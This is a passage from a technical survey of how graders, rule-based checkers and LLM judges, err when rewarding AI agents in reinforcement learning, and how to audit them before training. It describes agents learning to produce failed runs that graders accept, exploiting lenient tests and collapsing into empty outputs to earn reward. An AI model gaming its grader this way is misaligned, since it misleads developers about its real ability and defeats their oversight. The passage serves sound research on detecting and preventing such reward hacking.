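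With a harsher grader, small groups can reverse the order. Suppose that 5% of runs succeed and compare these two graders:

| Grader | J | Gap in very large groups | Gap in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts no failures, rejects half the successes | 0.5 | 3.20 | 1.28 |
| Accepts 10% of failures, rejects no successes | 0.9 | 2.56 | 2.00 |

In very large groups, perfect precision is worth rejecting half the successes. But in groups of eight, the harsh grader rejects every run in 82% of groups, and the agent learns faster on average from the grader with the higher J. More attempts can therefore make up for rejected successes only if the developer runs enough attempts at each task for some to be accepted.

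The same theory suggests starting with a strict threshold and relaxing it as the agent improves, or setting a stricter threshold for tasks the agent rarely completes. But a more capable agent's failures look more like successes, so even a fixed threshold may let through a growing share of them, which would be a reason not to relax it. The calculation also assumes random errors, and it offers no protection if the agent finds an error it can exploit.

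### Choosing the best of many attempts

A theorem from June 2026 seems to settle the matter in favour of precision. In Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, the setting is best-of-N selection, in which a model makes N attempts and a grader picks one that it accepts. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, and the grader has a false-positive rate $a$ and a false-negative rate $b$, the chance that the chosen attempt is correct approaches

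$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)\,a}$$

as N grows. This is the grader's precision. If the grader accepts no failures, the limit is 1 and false negatives only slow the approach to it. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, a grader with no errors needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of finding a success, and one that rejects half the successes needs 119. But if the grader accepts 10% of failures and rejects no successes, the limit is 34%, and no number of attempts can raise it.

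When a grader also has false positives, its false negatives do more than slow selection. For example, a grader that accepts 10% of failures and rejects half the successes has a limit of 21%.

The limit also holds only for a fixed model, whereas training changes the model. Suppose an agent learns only by imitating accepted runs, and after each round it succeeds as often as those runs did. Each round multiplies its odds of success by $(1-b)/a$. With 10% false positives ($a = 0.1$) and no false negatives ($b = 0$), an agent that starts at 5% success reaches 34% after one round, 84% after two and 98% after three. Repeated training can pass the limit as long as the errors are random and the false-positive rate stays fixed. If the agent learns to produce failures that the grader accepts, $a$ rises and the improvement can stop or reverse.

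Agrawal and colleagues also trained a process reward model, a grader that scores each step of a solution instead of the final result, to make fewer false positives. In a test of step grading, its false-positive rate fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while its false-negative rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. They then trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, once with the original grader and once with the new one. The new grader raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 31.2% to 42.5%. Scores also rose by 6.0 points on AMC and 1.6 on MATH-500, but fell by about 0.4 and 1.0 on two other sets.

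This result supports reducing false positives when they are this common. It does not favour precision over J, because J also rose, from 0.26 to 0.40, so a developer choosing by J would have picked the same grader.

### Training with harsh and lenient graders

Rad and colleagues made the cleaner comparison in their Python experiment, using two graders with the same J of 0.3. The harsh grader made only false negatives, and the lenient one made only false positives. The model solved 16.0% of held-out problems after training with the harsh grader and 14.6% after training with the lenient one.

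The advantage gap predicts this order. At the untrained model's success rate of 12.8%, the gap in groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, is about 0.75 for the harsh grader and 0.60 for the lenient one. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to their theory of late training, but that theory predicts the opposite order, because under it failures die out faster when the grader rejects no successes. The model was also still failing on about 85% of the problems, so it was far from the stage the theory describes.

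The result is evidence for a harsh grader on hard tasks when errors are random. But each program was a single response, and no one has published a comparison at equal J for agents that act over many steps. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a phone agent, UI-TARS-7B, with four graders. One was AndroidWorld's checking program, and the other three were different models given the same simple judge prompt.

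They trained the agent with GRPO on 553 versions of easy AndroidWorld tasks, with eight attempts per group and a limit of 20 steps per attempt. Only the grader differed. The checking program then scored all four agents. The error rates in the table follow from the graders' accuracy, precision and recall on 205 labelled runs.

| Grader | False positives | False negatives | J | Best success, easy tasks | Final success, all tasks |
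|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 1% | 13% | 0.86 | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 9% | 6% | 0.85 | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 3% | 24% | 0.72 | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | 14% | 6% | 0.79 | 39.9% | 25.9% |

The column for easy tasks shows the result for the best of several checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved during training. Judged by those results, J ranks the last two graders in the wrong order, since the Qwen judge has the higher J but trained the weaker agent. The false-positive rate ranks the middle two in the wrong order, since GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures than GPT-5-mini but trained a weaker agent.

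J/σ would put all four graders in the observed order if the agent succeeded in about 20% of its training runs. At a 40% success rate, it would put the Qwen judge ahead of GPT-5.2. Fitting four results under one assumed success rate is weak evidence for the formula, but the formula shows why any single measure of the grader may give the wrong order.

The study is also too small to rank the closest graders. It used three random seeds only in the final tests, and the reported computing time implies a single training run for each grader. Each checkpoint made 183 attempts at the easy tasks, so the difference between two agents has a standard error of roughly five points, before allowing for variation between training runs. GPT-5.2's 2.7-point lead over the Qwen judge is well within that range, and the agents trained with these two graders tied on the full set of tasks at the final checkpoint.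 On this evidence, a judge that rejects a quarter of the successes and one that accepts a seventh of the failures may be about equally good for training.

The checking program's lead is larger, but unlike the judges, it both rewarded the agent and scored the final test, so anything the agent learned from the program's quirks would have counted as success. Wang and colleagues therefore treat its result as an upper bound. Among the three judges, GPT-5-mini had the highest J and trained the best agent, although its false-positive rate was almost three times GPT-5.2's. This is weak evidence against putting precision above everything else.

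### Asking for agreement

Developers often make judges stricter by asking for several verdicts. Yang and colleagues query the same judge several times and reward a run if most of the answers say it succeeded or, in a stricter version, only if all of them do. They also show the judge every screenshot and leave out the agent's own responses, which may claim a success that never happened. (Sun and colleagues' results suggest removing only the reasoning, since the record of actions helps the judge.)

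Requiring a unanimous vote would screen out failures very effectively if the judges' verdicts were independent. Three judges that each accept 20% of failures and reject 10% of successes would all accept a failed run only 0.8% of the time. Together they would also reject 27% of successes, because a single wrong vote would be enough, so J would rise only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.72.

Running the same judge again works much less well, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *CUARewardBench* ran GLM-4.5V-106B twice with the fault-finding prompt and accepted a run only if both verdicts were positive. This rejected five more of the 133 failed runs than a single verdict did, but also 16 more of the 139 successful ones, so J fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

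The team had more success with three different judges: GLM-4.5V-106B with each of two prompts, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the prompt that asks for faults. It also left a run unlabelled when the judges disagreed, whereas a plain unanimity rule would count that run as a failure. The table gives the error rates among labelled runs, calculated from the published results.

| Rule for three judges | Runs without a label | False positives | False negatives | J |
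|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides | 0% | 20% | 14% | 0.66 |
| All must accept, otherwise failure | 0% | 7% | 43% | 0.50 |
| All must agree, otherwise no label | 35% | 10% | 7% | 0.83 |

Leaving out disputed runs gives much better labels than labeling them as failures. It avoids penalizing the 54 successful runs on which the judges disagreed. But the high J applies only to the easier runs, on which the judges agreed, and the developer has still paid to produce the disputed 35%.

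The discarded runs may also be the most useful. To correct an agent that usually forgets to save a file, training has to compare runs in which it saved the file with runs in which it didn't, and judges may disagree about those runs. The Youtu-Agent paper acknowledges that its rule might discard valuable examples, and does not test the rule in reinforcement learning.

### Judges that share errors

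The three judges in that experiment also made many of the same mistakes. They unanimously accepted nine of the 133 failed runs, compared with about one expected from their individual error rates if their errors had been independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a larger panel adds. The panel had nine models from seven families, and the task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

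$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the errors are unrelated, the panel is worth $k$ votes, and if all the judges make the same errors, it is worth one. The correlation was 0.39 on the main set of 1,000 items, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Five judges were worth 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

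Unanimous verdicts were therefore much less reliable than they seemed. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges is less than one. Methods that give more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and an independent one, even when they could use the correct answers.

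The panel scored 72.0% on the main set, and its best member scored 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison somewhat understates the panel's value, because a developer without labelled data does not know which judge is best. The average judge scored 67.5% on the main set, so the panel was a better choice there than a judge picked at random.

The results for agents are similar, although Kohli used sentence pairs, which are very different from agent runs, and deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Sun and colleagues gained only about one point of accuracy from a vote among their three best judges. In the table at the start of this section, the three-of-six vote with GPT-5-mini has a J of 0.82, while the simple judge, the best of the six methods, has 0.81 alone. Running all six methods takes about 17 times as many tokens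 as running the simple judge.

Requiring a unanimous vote removes most random false positives, but it misses the errors a developer most needs to catch, which are failed runs that look right to every judge. An agent that learns to produce such runs will earn a reward each time, however many similar judges have to agree. Unanimous voting also keeps the false negatives that the judges share and adds those that any one judge makes alone.

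Combining different kinds of evidence is more promising than adding another model that looks at the same screenshots. A program that reads the saved file can catch a note that looks finished on screen but was never saved, and a judge can notice an unwanted purchase that the program doesn't check for. Requiring both to accept a run makes sense when each is accurate alone. But WebArena's programs already reject nearly half of the successful runs, so also requiring a judge's approval would leave the agent very few successes to learn from.

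## Checking success labels before training

The reward an agent earns during training does not show whether its grader is accurate, because it also rises when the agent learns to fail in ways the grader accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during such training is in general not enough to detect accepted errors, and its remedy relies on extra audits of whether answers are correct. A developer therefore needs verdicts from a source other than the grader. The best time to collect them is before training, when a faulty grader has not yet changed the agent. It makes sense to start with the checks that need no human labels, because they take little effort and can expose faults that would waste the labellers' time.

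### Test the grader on cases with a known verdict

| Case | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution, or a run in which a person did the task | Success | The check requires something the task does not, or the task is impossible |
| An agent that stops at once, or an empty answer | Failure | The starting state already passes the check, or the judge accepts answers with no content |
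| A correct answer rewritten in another form | Success | The checker compares wording or notation instead of meaning |
| A correct answer or run with one requirement broken | Failure | The check omits that requirement or allows too much tolerance |
| The same run, graded several times | The same each time | The labels contain random error |

The reference solution is especially useful after someone changes a grader. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of coding tasks in which language models wrote new tests to replace lenient ones. In 61.9% of cases, the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Running that solution against the new tests once per task would catch all of these cases.

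If a task is, for example, to turn off notifications that are already off, an agent that does nothing can pass a program that inspects the device's settings. Running such an agent tests the program, and submitting an empty answer tests a judge in the same way. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a model trained on mathematics problems against a judge collapsed in 5 of 10 training runs, mostly into producing empty outputs. Submitting a few empty answers to the judge before training would probably have revealed the weakness.

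*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) shows how to test a checker on a large scale without human labels. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems by fixed rules, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. These rules cannot change an answer's meaning, so any rejection is a false negative. The table covers only the kinds of answer that each checker claims to handle.

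| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers that got a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade that compares text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows show the same software under two settings, which gave different verdicts on about half of the answers. Under the default setting, 93.0% of the wrong rejections involved spaces or punctuation. In some cases the checker accepted an expression but rejected it with a full stop at the end, which is easy to fix once noticed. Error rates in training would differ from these percentages, because a model does not produce every kind of rewrite equally often.

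The cascade shows why a developer should count missing verdicts separately. It accepted every equivalent answer it judged, and its only failures were crashes or timeouts. If the training software treats these missing verdicts as rejections, each one becomes a false negative. The remedy is to repair the parser and leave the comparison alone. Missing verdicts can also hide false positives. A grader that crashed on every wrong answer would have a false-positive rate of zero if the developer counted crashes as rejections.

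Xin also changed correct answers by one. The cascade rejected all of these below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up, because it allows a relative difference of 0.01%. Its overall acceptance rate for such answers, 16.0%, does not reveal this threshold. An error of one is harmless in a city's population but makes an order number useless, so the developer should test near misses for each kind of answer.

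If an exact program exists for some tasks, the developer can use it to check the grader on every possible case. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy written as code gives the right decision in each of 124,416 situations. An outdated copy missing one rule gives the wrong decision in 10.1% of them.

The closest thing to an equivalent answer for a judge of agent runs is the same run with a reworded closing message. If the screenshots show whether the task is complete, removing a confident claim of success should not change the verdict. This tests whether the judge is swayed by confident endings, a weakness that Sun and colleagues found.

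Repeated grading shows how much of a measured difference is luck, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that the Universal Verifier's kappa with human labels ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 even when the prompts were identical. An AI agent revising the verifier kept one change after a good score, then measured again without changing anything and got 0.64, so the good score had been partly luck.

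Someone who did not build the grader should also try to get failed runs accepted. A successful attempt shows that the grader may have an exploitable error, but not how often the agent would find it, so these attempts should be left out of the estimate of the ordinary false-positive rate. They should be repeated after each fix. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that researchers had retrained to resist known tricks, but a new search still found inputs that those judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Strengthening graders can still help. In a test of tool-using agents, it cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

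### Look for faulty tasks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two conditions that a test of agents must meet. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the evaluation is positive if and only if the agent succeeded. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers both conditions, along with how to report results. The checklist is for benchmarks, but training tasks need both properties too, because training on a task with a shortcut teaches the agent to take the shortcut.

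*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to a test of whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results. The developers found shortcuts in pilot runs and closed them. The working agent cannot access the held-out test data. A separate agent computes the score with a standard program instead of the working agent's own code, and another reads every run for attempts to game the evaluation. The developers checked this last agent against human judgement.

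Before the experiment on leaky tests, Zhang used a method that needs little compute to find coding tasks with lenient tests. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each task 16 times, then graded each attempt with both the ordinary tests and a much larger set. Of the programs that pass a task's ordinary tests, the share that fail the larger set is the task's leakiness. This score predicted well which tasks would reward faulty programs during training (the rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false positives.

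The method is weakest on hard tasks, because only programs that pass the ordinary tests can reveal a leak. On one task, only four of the 16 attempts passed, and none of the four was a false positive. Zhang calculates that this result is compatible with a true leakiness of 60%. But during training, more than half of the rewards for this task went to false positives. Developers should record such tasks as unknown rather than clean, and collect more attempts.

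The method also needs a stricter check, which agent tasks often lack. Labelling 16 runs for each of 250 tasks by hand would take over 3,000 hours at the pace of Sun and colleagues' annotators. It would be faster to use the attempts to choose which tasks to inspect. A task's check may be too lenient if a weak agent passes every time, or too harsh if no attempt passes, as was the case for most of the never-solved tasks in the SWE-Gym study.

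Published coding tasks need the same audit. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated search found faulty solutions that pass the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs that people had already screened. A single attempt was enough for 18.4%. On R2E-Gym, a set of coding tasks for training, the search succeeded on at least 25.0%. These figures count tasks where a determined search can find a weakness, so the share of ordinary faulty solutions that the tests accept could be much lower. But training is also a kind of search, so an agent might eventually find these weaknesses too.

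In the same audit, an automatic procedure fixed 9 of 11 weak tasks for $3.60. It ran each proposed repair before accepting it.

### Sample runs from the agent to be trained

The labelled runs should come from the agent the developer is about to train, with the same prompt, tools and step limit, because a grader's error rates depend on which agent produced the runs. Those rates can change as the agent improves, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the agent's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. Including some runs by a stronger agent gives a rough early estimate of the later rates.

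Labeling one run from each of many tasks is better than labeling many runs from a few. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a mathematics checker whose errors had a correlation of 0.53 among eight attempts at the same problem, though part of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problems. With that correlation, 200 runs from eight attempts at each of 25 tasks provide about as much information as 42 independent runs (200 divided by 1 + 7 × 0.53).

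The sample should also include every type of task, even rare ones. Yue and Vance's judge rejected nearly every correct answer about former states, but a random sample of 200 training questions would have contained only four or five on that topic. A few successes of each type are enough to detect a fault this severe. A grader that rejects 90% of the successes of some type has a 99% chance of rejecting at least three out of five, while a grader that rejects 10% has a less than 1% chance of doing so.

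Getting enough of both successes and failures is harder. If the agent succeeds in 5% of its runs, a random sample needs about 2,000 runs to contain 100 successes. A common shortcut is to balance the sample using the grader's verdicts. Bai and colleagues chose WebGym's 80 labelled runs this way, so that their evaluator had accepted nearly half at each level of difficulty.

Labelling equal numbers of accepted and rejected runs saves labour, but it distorts the estimated error rates unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose the grader accepts 20% of all runs. The developer labels 40 accepted runs, of which 30 truly succeeded, and 40 rejected runs, of which 2 truly succeeded.

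| | Within the 80 labelled runs | Among all the agent's runs |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 21% | 6% |
| False-negative rate | 6% | 21% |

The uncorrected figures describe a lenient grader, although the grader is actually harsh. The sample contains too many accepted runs, which inflates the number of false positives, and too few rejected ones, which hides false negatives. To correct this, let $q$ be the share of all runs that the grader accepts, $P$ the share of labelled accepted runs that truly succeeded, and $m$ the share of labelled rejected runs that truly succeeded. Then the true success rate $p$, the false-positive rate $a$ and the false-negative rate $b$ are

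$$p = qP + (1-q)m, \qquad a = \frac{q(1-P)}{1-p}, \qquad b = \frac{(1-q)m}{p}$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.19, so $a$ is 0.05/0.81 and $b$ is 0.04/0.19.

The estimate of $b$ is very uncertain because it depends on two successes among 40 rejected runs. A 95% interval for $m$ is about 1% to 17%, which puts the false-negative rate between 7% and 47%. When the grader rejects most runs, the developer should spend most of the labelling effort on those.

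WebGym's sample therefore measures precision better than recall, but even the precision estimate rests on only about 40 accepted runs. If 30 of those 40 were true successes, the 95% interval for precision would run from 60% to 86%. The sample also has only about five runs at each of the hardest levels, where the risk of harsh grading is greatest. Eighty runs are enough to reveal a very bad judge, but too few to estimate a judge's error rates on hard tasks.

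### Label the runs without the grader's verdict

People who see the grader's verdict first may adopt it, and then their labels measure how persuasive the grader is. CUAVerifierBench, a set of labelled runs that the Universal Verifier's developers published, shows how large this effect can be. Outside annotators practised on ten runs with known labels, then judged 106 runs by a web agent in two stages, with two annotators per run. First they saw the task, the run and the verifier's rubric without its scores. Then they saw the verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

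In the second stage, annotators changed 34 outcome judgements (16.6% of the total), moving 33 towards the verifier's verdict and one away from it. The table shows the verifier's measured quality before and after these changes.

| | Labels before seeing the verdict | Labels after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 91% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 4% |
| False-negative rate | 62% | 35% |
| Youden's J | 0.33 | 0.61 |
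| Successes among the 106 runs (implied by the rates) | about 30 | about 17 |

The verifier's J almost doubled, although the verifier itself did not change. The annotators may have corrected real mistakes, or they may have anchored on the verdict, meaning that their own judgement shifted towards it.

Some changes were clearly corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, and an annotator passed the run, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the filtered results, which anyone can confirm from the screenshot. The annotators did not simply defer to the verifier. Their labels differed from the verifier's on about 22 runs before the second stage and on about 10 after it.

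Another change looks more like a move to a stricter standard. The task was to find a weekly house-cleaning service. The agent selected a weekly filter on one site but recommended a provider from another source, and the annotator at first considered the requirement met. The verifier counted the requirement as unmet because nothing confirmed that this provider offered weekly cleaning, and a reasonable user might agree with either judgment.

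The larger problem is that the second stage could correct only one kind of mistake. The verifier's reasoning directs annotators to faults the verifier found, but if both missed a fault, nothing in the second stage would reveal it. The revised labels can therefore show that a harsh verdict was right, but they are a poor test for false positives that annotators and the verifier share. The rubric causes a similar problem even in the first stage, because annotators who work from it are likely to overlook any requirement it omits.

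So the revised labels are probably closer to the truth, but they are not independent of the verifier. The published comparison of the Universal Verifier with WebJudge and the WebVoyager judge on these 106 runs also uses the revised labels. This biases the comparison toward the Universal Verifier, because the annotators never saw the other two judges' reasons.

A better procedure has four steps:

1. Annotators list the task's requirements from the instruction before they see any rubric.
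2. They label the run without the grader's verdict or reasoning, and the developer keeps these labels.
3. Where the annotators and the grader disagree, another person examines the evidence for each side without knowing which side is the grader's.
4. The same person also reviews a random sample of the runs on which they agreed.

Without the last step, the review can raise the grader's measured accuracy but never lower it. It would correct the annotators' mistakes where the grader was right, without checking for mistakes that the grader and the annotators share.

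The developer should also hold out some labelled runs while revising the grader, because a false-positive rate measured on the runs used for revision is a best-case estimate. The Universal Verifier's rate was measured this way.

### Work out what the sample can show

Suppose a grader accepts 85 of 100 successful runs and 15 of 100 failed ones. Its J is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The standard error of J is

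$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_f} + \frac{b(1-b)}{n_s}}$$

where $n_f$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs. (This formula is for a sample drawn separately from failures and successes, or at random from all runs. A sample balanced by verdict needs the weights above.) Here the standard error is 0.05, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80. At the pace of Sun and colleagues' annotators, labelling these 200 runs would take about 157 hours, and the result could still not separate this grader from one with a J of 0.75. If the developer has to choose between two graders, both should grade the same runs, because the runs on which their verdicts differ then show directly which one is better.

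The usual formula fails when the grader makes no mistakes, because it gives a standard error of zero. With no false positives among $n$ failed runs, the largest false-positive rate still plausible at the 95% level is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$.

| Failed runs, all rejected | False-positive rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If an agent succeeds in 5% of its runs, a grader that accepts 6% of failed runs will give more than half of its rewards to failures, even if it also accepts every success.

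These calculations treat the runs as independent. When many runs come from the same few tasks, the real uncertainty is much larger. Zhang examined 2,821 programs and found that 47.6% were truly wrong. If the programs were independent, the 95% interval for that share would be about 46% to 49%. After allowing for programs that came from the same task, Zhang put it at 36% to 61%.

The number of failed runs matters as much as the total number of runs. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that finds and calls software tools, with a Qwen model as the judge. For each run, the judge decides whether the answer is complete, whether the tool results support its claims, and whether those results were sufficient evidence. The agent gets the full answer reward only if all three answers are yes. To check the judge, they labelled 100 "gold" runs. The judge agreed with the human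 labels on 89% of them for completeness, 83% for support and 81% for sufficiency. They conclude that the judge provides a reliable reward.

The figures do not support that conclusion, because they do not separate false positives from false negatives. "Gold" in this kind of work usually means reference examples of good quality, so the sample may contain few failures. Suppose 10 of the 100 answers were incomplete. If the judge rejected all 10, along with 11 of the 90 complete answers, it would reach 89% agreement and a J of 0.88. If it accepted all 10 and rejected one complete answer, it would also reach 89% agreement, but its J would be slightly below zero. Even if it rejected all 10, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 26%, because 10 answers are a small sample.

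Agreement on the three separate questions is also weak evidence about the accuracy of the full reward, which depends on all of them. The judge made at least one mistake on between 19% and 47% of the runs, depending on how much its mistakes on the three questions overlap. Yue and colleagues could settle much of this by publishing separate counts of the full reward's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections on runs by the agent they trained. A developer can still use a sample of successful reference runs to test for harsh grading, but can't learn anything about leniency from the number of successes in it.

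A developer should also decide what counts as passing before looking at the results, and check that a good grader would be likely to pass. If the rule requires no false positives among 50 failures, a grader that mislabels 2% of failures as successes would fail the test 64% of the time. If the rule allows up to three false positives, the same grader passes 98% of the time, and one that mislabels 15% of failures passes only 5% of the time.

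Before training, Zhang planned to check the labelling of false positives on a small sample. Zhang abandoned the first check because 8 of its 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. A second check failed because the labels on 6 of 20 programs marked as wrong did not hold up, and the plan's own figures had made that failure likely. Zhang then examined every program and required any future check to have at least an 80% chance of passing if the labels are sound.

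### Do not use a second judge as the reference

Checking the grader against another model is cheaper than collecting human labels, but it doesn't reveal errors that both models make. Suppose 50 of 100 runs fail, and both models accept the same 20 failures and make no other mistakes. They agree on every run, yet each has a false-positive rate of 40%. Nine judges in Kohli's study made so many of the same errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

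A developer learns more from disagreement between judges than from agreement, which cannot show that a grader is good. When two judges give different verdicts on a run with a clear outcome, one of them is wrong. If they differ on 20% of such runs, at least one of them must be wrong on 10% or more, so comparing judges can expose a bad grader.

Yue and colleagues also tested a smaller Qwen judge, which agreed with the human labels on 89%, 76% and 78% of runs. They take this as evidence that the verdicts are not specific to one model. But the two models come from the same family and were tested on the same 100 runs, so the test gives little information about failures that both would accept.

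Even when one judge is clearly better, treating its verdicts as the truth gives misleading error rates. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compares the WebVoyager judge with the Universal Verifier on 594 runs by a small web agent. The WebVoyager judge accepted 74.6% of the runs and the Universal Verifier 37.9%. Measured against the Universal Verifier, the WebVoyager judge has a false-positive rate of 60%. But the Universal Verifier rejected 31% of successes and accepted 8% of failures on the outside annotators' runs. If its error rates were the same here, about 49% of the runs truly succeeded. Up to two fifths of the WebVoyager judge's false positives could then be successes that the Universal Verifier wrongly rejected. The WebVoyager judge would still be lenient, but perhaps much less so than a 60% false-positive rate implies.

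A second judge can reduce the number of human labels a developer needs, for example by helping choose which runs people examine. But Zhang cites a proof that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction of its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

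## How well a check before training predicts the result

A check before training can rule out a bad grader, but it predicts poorly which of two reasonable graders will train the better agent. It also cannot show how accurate the grader will be once the agent produces runs unlike those in the sample. Most of the evidence comes from models that give a single answer, not from agents that act over many steps.

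### Accuracy on a fixed set

The best evidence that a check before training predicts anything about the result comes from mathematics. For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected one correct and one wrong answer to each of 1,000 questions and had at least two people label every answer. A grader sees the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The team then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GRPO on mathematics problems, using graders with different scores on this set.

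Half of the answers are correct, so accuracy is (1 + J)/2, which lets the table include J as well. The last column follows Gupta and Joshi. Yan and colleagues say only that weak judges may make the model worse.

| Judge | Accuracy | Youden's J | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse than before |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse than before |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better than before |
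| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Better than before |

If the errors were random, even a judge with a J of 0.22 should have improved the model, only more slowly. The weaker judges' errors were therefore probably systematic, or more common on the training problems than on the test set. The gap between 81% and 92% is not a general threshold, because it comes from only four judges and one small model, and Sumyk and Kosovan's desktop agents improved under a judge with a J of about 0.23.

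A judge's score also depends on whether the test supplies a reference answer. Without it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4%. Judges of agents often have no reference answer, so a high score on a test that supplies one would be misleading.

The choice of answers matters too. Yan and colleagues made a harder set from 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. Math-Verify, the rule-based checker, scored 67.0% on the ordinary set and 76.0% on the hard one, while Qwen3-4B scored 92.0% and 72.4%. The two sets rank these graders in opposite orders. (Only 29% of the hard answers are correct, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%.)

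A much more accurate grader may improve the trained model only slightly. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to decide whether an answer matches a reference. One judged 97.5% of test answers correctly, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as the source of reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

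Much of the 32-point gap comes from multiple-choice and other questions that a mathematics checker handles badly. On mathematics questions alone, the scores were 96.4% and 86.7%. A model can also learn to avoid a rule's wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi note that models trained with Math-Verify learned to put their answers in the box it looks for, so its trouble with other formats no longer mattered.

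Two graders with the same accuracy can also train very different agents. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, taught small networks to land a simulated spacecraft using only comparisons of which of two attempts went better from a given moment on. The final score was 262 with correct comparisons and 70 when Yu flipped about 25% of them independently. When Yu flipped the same share, but mostly in comparisons between nearly equal attempts, the score was 258.

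Errors about nearly equal attempts did little harm because the agent loses little by learning the wrong order, whereas independent flips also reversed clear comparisons. The training method also mattered. When Yu added a learned model that predicts each comparison from the two starting positions and subtracts the prediction, the independent flips did no measurable damage.

### Rewards that do not separate runs

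Accuracy also omits something that GRPO needs, which is a difference in reward between runs in the same group. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, define two measures of this:

- The tie rate is the average share of pairs in a group that get the same reward.
- The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every run gets the same reward.

If six answers in a group of eight get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie. The tie rate is 54%, but the group's scores are not all the same.

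Two small models were trained on open-ended medical and scientific questions. A judge scored each answer against a rubric, either by marking each criterion true or false or by rating it from 0 to 10. The table compares the ratings with the true-or-false verdicts.

| Judge | Accuracy with ratings | Comparisons in which ratings trained the better model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in all four settings | 7 of 8 |
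| Qwen2.5-3B | Higher in three of four settings | 3 of 8 |

With each judge, one format was usually more accurate, but training with it produced the worse model more often. Zhang and colleagues note that ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven. This may explain the gains with GPT-OSS-20B, but ratings also reduced ties with the Qwen judge, where they did not help overall. Fewer ties are useful only if the scores reflect real differences between responses, since even a grader that gave random scores would produce almost no ties.

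The differences are also small. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings improved the trained models by about 1.1 points out of 100 on average. Three models, not people, voted on the reference labels, and one of the three also scored the trained models. In another comparison, lower accuracy did accompany worse training results. When the judge assessed all the criteria in one call, it was less accurate in seven of eight settings, more groups were uniform in all eight, and the trained model was better in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

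A finer scale does not always remove ties. When Yu asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to rate descriptions of landings from 0 to 10, half the pairs tied because the model gave about half the descriptions a 0 or a 9. Ranking the descriptions ordered 66% of pairs correctly, compared with 55% for the ratings, counting a tie as half right.

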